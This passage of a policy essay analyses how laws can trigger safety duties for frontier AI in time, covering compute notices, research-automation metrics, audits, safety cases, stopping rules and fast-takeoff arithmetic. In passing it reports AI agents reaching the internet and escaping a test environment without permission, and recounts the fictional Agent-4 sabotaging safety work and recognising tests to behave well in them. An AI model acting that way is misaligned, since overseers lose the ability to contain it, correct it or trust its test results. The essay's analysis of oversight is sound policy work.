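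The RAND researchers advise preparing plans in advance and reconsidering them when an observable event occurs, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. They say these events should make governments revise their assumptions, but do not propose them as legal thresholds. A law could similarly require more frequent tests after such an event and reserve the costly safeguards for stronger evidence.

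### Signs that AI is automating AI research

Research automation could give an earlier warning than tests of hacking or biology. If AI does more of the building of AI, dangerous abilities of every kind may arrive sooner, including some that nobody has written a test for. Ziosi and colleagues list this possibility among the problems California still has to address. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

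Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for this purpose. The easiest to collect is the capital share of research spending:

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

A company that spends $600 million of a $1 billion research budget on computing has a capital share of 60%. If it later spends $1.2 billion out of $1.5 billion, the share rises to 80%. The rise may mean that AI has taken over people's work, but it could also mean that the company is training larger models or paying more for chips. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest also looking at how the company uses its computers. A shift towards running models for its own staff rather than for customers would be a better sign of automation.

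Another metric is how researchers spend their day. Software would sort their work into activities, and the company would report the typical share of time spent on each. A shift from writing code to directing AI or checking its output would be clear evidence of automation that a benchmark cannot provide. Employees might reasonably object to the monitoring, and the software would miss time they spend thinking about a problem outside work.

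Chan and colleagues also want companies to list which actions an AI system may take, such as changing important software or launching a training run, and how much human approval each needs. Permissions change before the system uses its new powers, so an authority could learn of them earlier from this list than from a record of completed work. The list could also support the kind of review Anthropic held before letting Mythos Preview act on its systems. But it may be misleading if managers grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them.

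Many of the 14 metrics lag behind events, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Some also rise slowly just when research is speeding up most. Suppose AI does a share *a* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. Research then runs 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. Automating the first half of the work doubles the speed. Going from 90% to 95% also doubles it, from 10 times the old pace to 20, although a metric of the automated share rises by only five points. Real AI systems take time and make mistakes, so the actual gains would be smaller. But a law triggered only by a large change in the metric could miss the last few steps, which matter most.

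#### Anthropic's index

Anthropic publishes a measure of this kind. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that the company sorts its AI research work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

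The share grew at least 26-fold in six months, so it doubled about every 39 days or faster. If it kept doubling at that pace, it would pass 50% about five weeks after the August reading, but if it rose by the same number of percentage points each month, it would take almost six months. Legislators writing a law with a trigger at 50% would have to choose between these very different forecasts based on a short record. The index also does not show how much faster the research is going, because people may still spend a long time supervising the work or waiting for experiments.

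Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A newer model might rate the same work differently, so the index could change even if the work had not. An outside evaluator could check for this by rating a random sample by hand and by having one model rate both the February and the August work. These checks would matter more once a duty depended on the index, because companies might understate automation to avoid government intervention, as Chan and colleagues warn.

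According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which publishes similar figures, has proposed a level at which its metrics would limit its work. They also cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. The researchers doubted that anyone could draw an effective red line, and one thought that a more concrete line would be less closely connected to the danger. This is a strong objection to banning research at a fixed percentage, but a weaker one to using that percentage to decide how often a company must report. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments start collecting some of the metrics confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

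### Reports, audits and evaluators inside companies

Some duties apply all the time, without anyone first having to prove that a model is dangerous. California and New York, for example, require quarterly summaries of internal risk. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would also require developers to report publicly and regularly on their overall risk and to engage independent evaluators. But a report covers only what the company knows, and a new capability goes unreported until the next report.

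The delay is a serious problem for the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028. An ability that emerges at a random time would wait half a year on average for the next audit. A measure that doubles every 89 days grows about fourfold in half a year and 17-fold in a year. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. An auditor can do more good by checking whether a company ran its tests on time, kept proper records and followed its own framework. A company that expects this check has more reason to meet its shorter deadlines during the year.

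Evaluators who work inside a company all year could shorten the wait much more. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. As a first step, Anthropic, which he heads, promised to take in outside evaluators. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that their access would be permanent. They would have the same access as employees. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes their work as checking whether the company follows its safety practices, reporting incidents and examining a model's alignment during training.

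OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* adds that Amodei wanted the evaluators to confirm that companies were spending enough time on safeguards, but was not asking companies to stop training models.

The attack on Hugging Face gives some idea of what this could change. METR and Redwood Research arrived only after the attack. An evaluator already working at OpenAI could have seen the agents' messages in May and the alert on 27 June, and might have connected them. But OpenAI's own employees also had employee-level access and failed to connect them. An evaluator would have needed time to look at the right logs and a reason to think they mattered.

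The arrangement speeds up reporting only if evaluators can go to an authority without the company's consent. Evaluators can also adopt the assumptions of the people they work with, and a company that admits them voluntarily can later restrict what they see. A statute could protect their access and require the company to tell officials if it dismisses them.

Amodei has since moved towards legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, proposes principles for a law alongside Anthropic's voluntary measures. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi notes that Amodei presents his five main elements as a minimum. Thezvi also doubts that leading by example will work, because he considers even Anthropic's practices far from adequate. If thezvi is right, evaluators who confirm that a company follows its own rules would provide less safety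 than their access suggests.

### Permission to continue training

A stricter rule would allow a training run to continue only if a safety case supports it, a condition OpenAI described in September 2026. The company would have to stop until it could provide evidence of safety, whereas most triggers let it continue until there is evidence of danger. Slow testing would then delay the company's own work without exposing the public to more risk.

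A long training run would need several checkpoints. In the earlier example, the company might have to present a safety case after 5 × 10^24 operations, on 29 March, and another when the run passes 10^25, on 27 April. An ability that emerged on 30 March would go unexamined for four weeks. This delay matters more if the model is already working as an agent with access to tools than if it is only processing text. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission during training.

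If each of the 5,000 chips costs $2 an hour, stopping a run costs $240,000 a day, and a ten-day review costs $2.4 million. With 100,000 chips, the review would cost $48 million. The company could reduce the loss by using the chips for other work or by preparing most of the argument before the checkpoint. Rivals in places without the rule would keep training during the review.

Deciding what counts as a good safety case is harder. A case based on the model's lack of dangerous abilities still depends on how well testers can elicit those abilities. For a more capable model, the company has to show that it could contain the model even if it misbehaved. Bodkin and colleagues report that researchers have outlined how to make such an argument, but that nobody has yet demonstrated one for a powerful and possibly misaligned model. A demanding regulator might therefore stop all frontier training, while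 a lenient one might approve safety cases that prove very little. If the company approves its own case, the decision is made by the people with the most to gain from continuing.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a narrower condition. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a change to the training method, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, they would have to stop developing it, and the company could not release anything that depended on it until they had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release models. Bodkin and colleagues propose this because AI is writing more and more code that people barely read. In the open-source AI projects they studied, they found that the output of code had risen while human reviewers commented less per line.

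Such an audit doesn't require testing what the model can do, and it could catch a company losing control of its research before anything went wrong. But understanding a training method doesn't reveal what the resulting model will be able to do, as Bodkin and colleagues accept when they exempt staff from explaining the root causes of a model's behaviour. Auditors would also examine only a sample. The audit seems useful as a check on research done largely by AI, but it can't replace a test of the finished model.

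A fixed delay is simpler. Bodkin and colleagues mention a proposal by Lifland and others for a compulsory wait before a company may use a new model for AI research. A 30-day wait would have given the reviewers of Mythos Preview much more than the 24 hours they had, without anyone having to show that the model was dangerous. But it would also delay harmless models, and some of the behaviour that worried Anthropic appeared only when many employees used the model.

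### The price of false alarms

Ziosi and colleagues call the choice between acting too soon and too late the "evidence dilemma". An early trigger can ease this dilemma if it requires only a notice or a test, because officials then get evidence on which to base later rules. If it imposes a ban, the government bears the full risk of being wrong and learns less about the model.

An invented example shows the trade-off in setting a trigger. Suppose an ability becomes dangerous when a model can complete 40-hour tasks, and the length of the tasks that leading models can complete doubles every 89 days. Developers train 20 models in a year, and two of them can complete 40-hour tasks. Each time a model meets the trigger, its developer spends $5 million on safeguards.

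| Alarm level | Time from alarm to danger | Models that set off the alarm | Needless activations | Cost of needless safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 89 days | 4 | 2 | $10 million |
| 10 hours | 178 days | 8 | 6 | $30 million |
| 5 hours | 267 days | 14 | 12 | $60 million |

Each time regulators halve the alarm level, they gain 89 days, but whether that is worth the money depends on how long the response takes. In the earlier hypothetical chain, a company needed 104 days on average and 149 at worst to detect an ability and put safeguards in place. The 20-hour alarm is too late for the average case. Lowering it to 10 hours costs another $20 million and leaves enough time even in the worst case. Lowering it to 5 hours costs a further $30 million and adds time the company doesn't need if its tests are accurate. If the tests reveal only half of a model's real ability, every alarm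 comes 89 days late, and only the 5-hour alarm leaves enough time.

A needless activation can still be useful. Stronger security for a model that turns out to be harmless will also protect the next model, and a company that has rehearsed its response will probably act faster when the danger is real. However, the table leaves out the harm to security researchers who lose access to their tools, and staff who have seen many false alarms may dismiss a real warning.

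Lawmakers can reduce these costs by matching the duty to the strength of the evidence. A compute estimate or a rise in research automation could trigger a duty to give notice and test more often. A test result near the danger level could lead to temporary restrictions that end when better tests rule the ability out. But the strongest safeguards would still not apply until the capability is measured. A legislature that wants them in place before then has to accept that developers will sometimes pay for them unnecessarily.

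The table compares the designs with an ordinary capability trigger, stage by stage. "Same" means that a design does not shorten the stage.

| Design | Waiting | Elicitation | Decision | Reporting | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice based on training compute | Removed | Removed | Mostly removed | Can end before training starts | Preparation can start early |
| Forecast of capability | Removed if the forecast is right | Same for the tests behind the forecast | Same, since someone chooses the forecast | Same | Starts early |
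| Lower alarm level | Same, but the alarm fires earlier | Same | Same | Same | Starts early |
| Research automation metrics | Limited to the interval between measurements | Removed | Same until a law sets a level | Same unless reports are regular | Can start early |
| Periodic reports | Same | Same | Same | Limited to the interval between reports | Same |
| Evaluators inside companies | Shortened | Shortened if they run tests | Shortened if they can challenge the company | Nearly removed if they can contact an authority | Same |
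| Annual audits | Up to a year | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Safety case before training continues | Limited to the interval between checkpoints | Same, but training waits | Same, but training waits | Removed if an authority reviews the case | Training has already stopped |

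## Whether a fast takeoff defeats triggers that depend on measurement

An alarm set at a quarter of the dangerous level gives a company 178 days to respond if capability doubles every 89 days. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research, each doubling could take less time than the one before, and the same alarm would give less and less warning. In a fast takeoff, years of progress in AI fit into months or less, chiefly because AI does the research. The argument that this would defeat every after-the-fact trigger has four premises:

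1. AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, so the doubling time of capability shrinks.
2. The stages of a legal response take a fixed amount of calendar time.
3. Danger rises with capability.
4. Some of the harm cannot be undone.

If all four premises are true, then beyond some pace of progress, any duty triggered by a measurement begins too late to prevent the worst harm. The arithmetic is sound, because the permissible lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, but each premise is open to doubt.

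### How AI research could speed itself up

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce of the company that built them, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. Better software alone could drive the loop, because a company can put an improved model to work almost at once, whereas new chips and data centres take years. The paper appeared in September, and its authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

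AI could add a very large number of researchers to the workforce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and on a benchmark of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens for what would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate applies only once AI matches expert researchers and costs no more to run than today's models.

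More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find. Let A be the quality of a company's software and E the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where β reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find and λ reflects how much extra progress comes from extra labour. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more labour, so E rises in step with A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ exceeds β, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and if β exceeds λ, progress slows down. The ratio r = λ/β therefore has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate.

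Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan, Winter and colleagues averaged the underlying figures and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the last. Software progress now doubles the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. Starting from that pace, research would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's rate would then take five weeks.

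These figures are uncertain. In two of the three research areas, the 90% interval for r extends below 1, where progress would fade. The data also come from years when computing power grew rapidly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the added computing power. But most estimates leave out post-training and scaffolding, so the true value could be higher.

Other things could slow the loop even if r is above 1. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Nobody knows whether their experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but if they do, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Some tasks may be hard to automate and hold up the rest. A large training run can take three months or more, and adding researchers does not shorten it, although a company can keep improving an existing model while it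 waits.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, emphasizes how long each trip around the loop takes. Ord finds that runaway growth, in which capability heads towards infinity at a finite date, is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. But he also identifies kinds of growth that are faster than exponential but never run away in this sense. A legal trigger could fail under that sort of growth too, since capability only has to grow faster than the law can respond.

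### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Chan, Winter and colleagues model what would happen after full automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether today's partial automation already sustains its own acceleration, meaning that progress would keep getting faster even if the number of people and chips stayed the same. Their condition is

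return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is taken to be about 1. With capability measured on an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, the last term is about 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher on the index must make research about 15% more productive.

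Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

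However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points each added 2% and the last eight each added 17%, the total would still be about fourfold, but the loop would already have crossed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point is increasing. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who cite their work, agree that the threshold has not yet been crossed and think newer systems are approaching it. The two groups disagree more about how much weight to put on such rough numbers than about the present situation.

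Evidence from inside the companies is suggestive but hard to convert into a growth rate. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these results don't measure a speed-up of real training, because they depend on how much the starting code can be improved.

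Anthropic also asked models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice. A separate Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases. In another set of moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The first result shows improvement between models, but it doesn't show that AI has better research judgement than people.

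Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether the releases of early 2026 marked the start of a takeoff. Mythos Preview was a single data point, and its abilities could have come from an unusually large training run that Anthropic might not be able to repeat.

A takeoff can cause trouble for the law even if it does not sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which occur when AI improves some parts of the work but not others. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed to 55% of the original amount, and making it perfectly efficient cuts the total only to half. Progress therefore stalls after efficiency has doubled once. But if a spurt in another part of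 the work doubled a dangerous ability twice in a month, it would use up a fourfold safety buffer before progress stalled.

### *AI 2027* as a worked case

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of a fast takeoff at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. It covers the same events from inside the company, in government and in public, so it can show when each legal duty would have begun. The last column of the table gives the speed of OpenBrain's research into better algorithms, relative to research without AI.

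| Model | Internal use begins | US officials learn of it | Public learns of it | Speed of algorithmic research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Late 2025 | Early 2026, on release | 1.5 times, later 2 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | January to February 2027 | No release by October 2027 | 3 times |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | By May 2027 | July 2027, through the weaker Agent-3-mini | 4 times, rising to 25 by August |
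| Agent-4 | September 2027 | By October 2027 | October 2027, through a leak | 50 times |

This section assumes that California's SB 53 covers OpenBrain throughout, and that the New York and Illinois laws apply from January 2027 as planned. The compute trigger works well. Agent-1's training uses 4 × 10^27 operations, 400 times the European threshold, so the EU would expect OpenBrain to give notice before training starts, unless the company argues that it doesn't yet plan to put the model on the market.

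The release trigger works badly. OpenBrain would owe a transparency report for Agent-1 in early 2026, for a cheaper version later that year, and for Agent-3-mini in July 2027, but not for Agent-2. A report on the full Agent-3 might come due in August, five months after OpenBrain began using it, when American officials give close allies limited access. The UK's AI institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but it covers only external deployment, so in May the institute knows nothing about Agent-3.

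The reviews of internal use under the state laws would happen on time, in January, March and September, but OpenBrain would conduct them itself. The quarterly summaries would soon be out of date. If they are due at the end of each quarter, California would first learn of Agent-2 at the end of March, when OpenBrain already has Agent-3. By June, research is ten times as fast as it would be without AI, so the company makes two and a half years' worth of algorithmic progress between summaries.

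In January, the safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself on its own if it escaped from the company. A company framework with a threshold for this ability would call for much stronger security. In February, Chinese agents steal the weights of Agent-2, the world's most capable model. The theft would not be a critical safety incident under the state laws because no deaths or injuries are reported, but OpenBrain tells the White House anyway.

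In September, researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging work on its own safety. This could fall under the state laws' category for models that deceive their developers. With algorithmic progress at 50 times its normal speed, California's 15-day reporting deadline would allow two years' worth of progress, and New York's 72-hour deadline would allow five months' worth. OpenBrain could also say that it had not yet discovered an incident, because the evidence is circumstantial and its leaders consider it inconclusive.

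The scenario only partly supports the claim that measurement comes too late. Officials know about Agent-2 within weeks, and the President sees an early version of Agent-3 by May. Outside evaluators get Agent-3-mini a week before its release and find that, after fine-tuning, it gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions for making a biological weapon. OpenBrain releases it anyway. In these cases somebody measured the danger in time, but no law required the company to stop.

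In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that he and his co-authors tried to get the main course of events in *AI 2027* right, but that many of the specific details are individually unlikely. They thought that progress in 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than in the scenario, where OpenBrain goes from an AI that can replace its best programmers in March to a superintelligence in December. Those nine months would become almost four years at the slower pace, which is enough time for most legal responses, but less than eight weeks at the faster one.

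### The response chain at shorter doubling times

In the earlier hypothetical case, a company needed 104 days on average, and 149 at worst, to take effective action after a model gained a new ability. The table repeats the calculation for faster growth. The last column shows the alarm level at which the average response would be just in time if danger begins when a model can complete 40-hour tasks.

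| Doubling time | Growth in 104 days | Growth in 149 days | Longest lag with a fourfold buffer | Alarm level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.25 times | 3.2 times | 178 days | 18 hours |
| 30 days | 11 times | 31 times | 60 days | 3.6 hours |
| 10 days | 1,350 times | 31,000 times | 20 days | Under 2 minutes |

These rates roughly match stages of *AI 2027*. At the start of the scenario, about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power, and only the algorithmic progress speeds up. If capability normally doubles every four months, it would double every 30 days at some point between March and June 2027, and about every 10 days in August.

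With a doubling time of 30 days, the fourfold buffer lasts 60 days. Analysis, reporting and response take 59 of them, so a test would have to find the ability within a day after it emerges. If tests are 90 days apart, the chance of that is about one in 90. With a doubling time of 10 days, the buffer lasts 20 days. Analysis and reporting alone take 29, so the buffer runs out before the company's report is due.

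A company could set its alarm lower, but at the fastest rate the alarm would have to go off at tasks that take a person less than two minutes. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could already do four-minute tasks in March 2024. Every leading model since then would have set off the alarm, so the duty it triggers would have applied permanently to all frontier models.

The largest numbers in the table shouldn't be taken literally. A model at 1,350 times the 40-hour level would complete tasks that take a person 27 working years, and METR already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Growth would also probably level off before reaching that point. In an example from *AI 2027*, research suddenly becomes 100 times as fast, and the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 then halves every few days, but perhaps only five to ten times before progress levels off. Growth of 1,350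 times requires slightly more than ten doublings. Still, the calculation shows that a chain of this length is far too slow at such a pace, whatever the exact factor.

A constant doubling time is a simplification. In the model of Chan, Winter and colleagues, the first doubling takes 137 days and the second 104, so a fourfold buffer initially lasts 241 days. About 15 months later, two doublings take only 46 days in total. A buffer that a legislature fixed at the start would therefore last about four-fifths less time. These are doublings of software quality, and a dangerous ability might grow faster or slower.

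### Whether the legal stages must stay slow

Automation could also speed up several stages of the response. AI agents could test a new model every day, look for better ways to elicit its abilities, and draft the report. In the invented case, suppose automation cuts the average wait for a test from 45 days to one and the analysis from 14 days to two, while reporting still takes 15 days and the response 30. The total delay falls from 104 days to 48. With a doubling time of 30 days, growth over those 48 days is about threefold, which is within a fourfold buffer. With a doubling time of 10 days, growth is about 28-fold, which far exceeds it.

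To keep up at the faster rate, the company and the authority would have to shorten the last two stages as well. If the report goes out within a day and the company takes no more than two days to switch on safeguards it has already built, the whole chain takes six days and capability grows by only 1.5 times. Computers could easily carry out these steps in time, but it is hard to decide in advance what the safeguards will be and to give someone the power to impose them without a long debate. Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that governments must likewise prepare policy measures in general beforehand and activate them as evidence arrives.

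Human judgement could still be the slowest step. Anthropic found that once Claude was writing most of its code, people reviewing the code became the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. A state office that received a daily report from every developer would have the same problem, and it could not hand the decisions to AI as readily as a company can.

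Automated tests also have to be trustworthy. Anthropic estimates that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. That is useful, but it would be a poor success rate for a test that decides whether a dangerous model may run. Testing an AI with another AI is riskier still if both might hide things. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 checks the cleverer Agent-4, which recognises the tests and behaves well in them. Some tests also can't go much faster. An AI can attempt a simulated cyberattack in hours, but a study of whether novices can grow a microbe takes at least as long as the microbe takes to grow.

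### Which dangers outrun the law

Better AI also helps defenders, so danger does not always rise with capability. In computer security, the same model can find a weakness and write the fix. But Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious weaknesses within weeks, and that the difficulty then became fixing them quickly enough. Chan, Winter and colleagues expect a larger imbalance in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

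Acceleration may also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to come first in tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, because a model can train on these without waiting for results from the physical world. Hacking is similar to these tasks, so a legal threshold for cyberattacks would probably become outdated sooner than one for biological weapons. A single testing interval for every danger would therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

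The premise about irreversible harm narrows the argument further. When the US government objected to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew it within hours, and its users lost access but suffered no permanent harm. A late duty is still useful for reversible harms like this. It does much less good after a theft of weights, the release of a pathogen, or the escape of a model that can copy itself to other computers. For such events the fast-takeoff argument is strong even at moderate speeds, because a response one day late may be no better than one a year late.

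### An alarm before the fast phase

A takeoff that builds gradually leaves time for warning. In the model of Chan, Winter and colleagues, officials could notice an acceleration when the second doubling took 104 days, down from 137 for the first. They would then have about nine months before research was going ten times as fast. A trigger tied to the pace of research could therefore fire while the 104-day chain was still fast enough, and impose duties designed for the faster phase.

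Officials would have to recognise a 24% fall in the doubling time, but published estimates of today's doubling time, 89 days and about four months, already differ by more than that. A company that waited six months to confirm that a speed-up was sustained would use up most of the nine months. Officials could act on weaker evidence, but they would then sometimes mistake one good model for a takeoff, the error Todd warns against.

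Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, because these shares would show how close the loop of AI improving AI is to sustaining itself. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to require such figures. They point out that current reporting laws either cover internal research poorly or don't specify what to measure. Even if the figures came too late to stop a particular model, officials could still learn from them early enough that their deadlines had become too long.

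### A duty to report and a duty not to proceed

The fast-takeoff argument depends on capability continuing to grow while the company and the authorities decide what to do. That happens if the company only has a duty to report, because it can keep training and using its models in the meantime. A duty to wait until a model passes a test could prevent that growth.

Suppose a company's model reaches an alarm level on 1 March, and capability at the company is doubling every 10 days. Under a reporting duty, the authorities and the company take effective action on 13 June, when the company's best model is about 1,350 times as capable. If the rule instead requires the company to stop work at the alarm until it passes a test, its best model on 13 June is still the one it had on 1 March. The company has lost 104 days of work, and the public has faced little extra risk from that company's work.

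A rule that limits how far a developer can advance without permission still depends on measurement, but slow testing delays the developer's own work, as it would under a required safety case. The developer therefore has good reason to test daily and prepare its safeguards early. A faster takeoff makes a reporting duty less effective, but it doesn't let a developer that obeys this rule advance any further without permission.

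For this to work, the company must pause both training and the model's use in research. Otherwise, new ideas pile up during the pause, and progress jumps when training resumes. In *AI 2027*, the safety team asks OpenBrain to shelve Agent-4 entirely and return to Agent-3. The rule also needs a clear point at which work stops. OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day, so a rule that applied only to new models might never take effect.

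Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period, which could deal with continuous training. A limit of one doubling every 90 days would make a fourfold buffer last 180 days, however fast the company could otherwise advance. This would directly address the first premise of the argument. But someone would have to measure each doubling reliably, and METR can no longer do that at the frontier.

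A faster takeoff also increases the pressure to break or weaken a stopping rule. When research runs 50 times as fast as normal, a company that waits a week gives up almost a year of algorithmic progress at the normal pace. OpenBrain is about two months ahead of its Chinese rival, so a month-long review would use up half its lead. Its leaders use this to argue against shelving Agent-4. A company in that position will look for an easier test, and a government that fears the rival may help it do so.

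Anthropic favors having the option of a coordinated pause and expects it would join one if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It notes that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Verification is difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. A national law could bind domestic companies, and evaluators working inside those companies could confirm that they had stopped, but neither would reach a developer abroad. Chan, Winter and colleagues also warn that a government could use badly designed powers to hold back every company except one it favors.

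Some people who take a fast takeoff seriously would not write a stopping rule now. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball treats superintelligence within a few months to two years of serious automation as a real possibility. Even in his most cautious scenario, noticeably better models arrive every one or two months, so about two or three would be released during a 104-day response. But he doubts that officials could design good technical standards, and he thinks advanced AI will soon change which standards are possible and desirable.

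Ball would instead have independent private organisations, overseen by federal agencies, check whether companies keep their own safety promises, much as auditors check company accounts. This would make companies' reports more believable and avoid fixing today's ideas in law. It would do little about speed, because a verifier that reports a broken promise after the fact must still wait for the same earlier steps. Ball also suggests that insurers could refuse to cover a developer that fails verification. If the cover lapsed automatically and the company could not afford to operate without it, that would amount to a private duty not to proceed.

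### Sudden jumps

A single jump larger than the safety buffer can defeat a trigger that depends on measurement, even when average progress is slow. Suppose a company's models become eight times as capable in a year, an average doubling time of four months, but the whole gain comes with one new model. The old model is at a fifth of the dangerous level, just below an alarm set at a quarter. The new one is at 1.6 times the dangerous level. It passes the alarm and the dangerous level at the same time, so testing the old model every day would not have helped.

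Jumps in capability may become more common if AI takes over research. Large training runs take months, and researchers who work ten times as fast will have collected many more improvements by the time the next run begins. The steps between models could then grow larger even if the time between them stays the same. Ord emphasizes the time needed to go around the loop. A long interval gives officials time to prepare, but it may also make the next step bigger.

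Testers can sometimes see a jump coming by examining a model partway through training, but they may still miss an ability that appears only when the company adds new tools or a last missing skill. Keeping each new model isolated until testers have examined it is more reliable, because nobody has to predict the size of the jump. Anthropic took this approach in its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, though the review missed the model's worst behaviour. The harm a jump can do then depends mainly on how secure the isolation is. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment meant to contain them.
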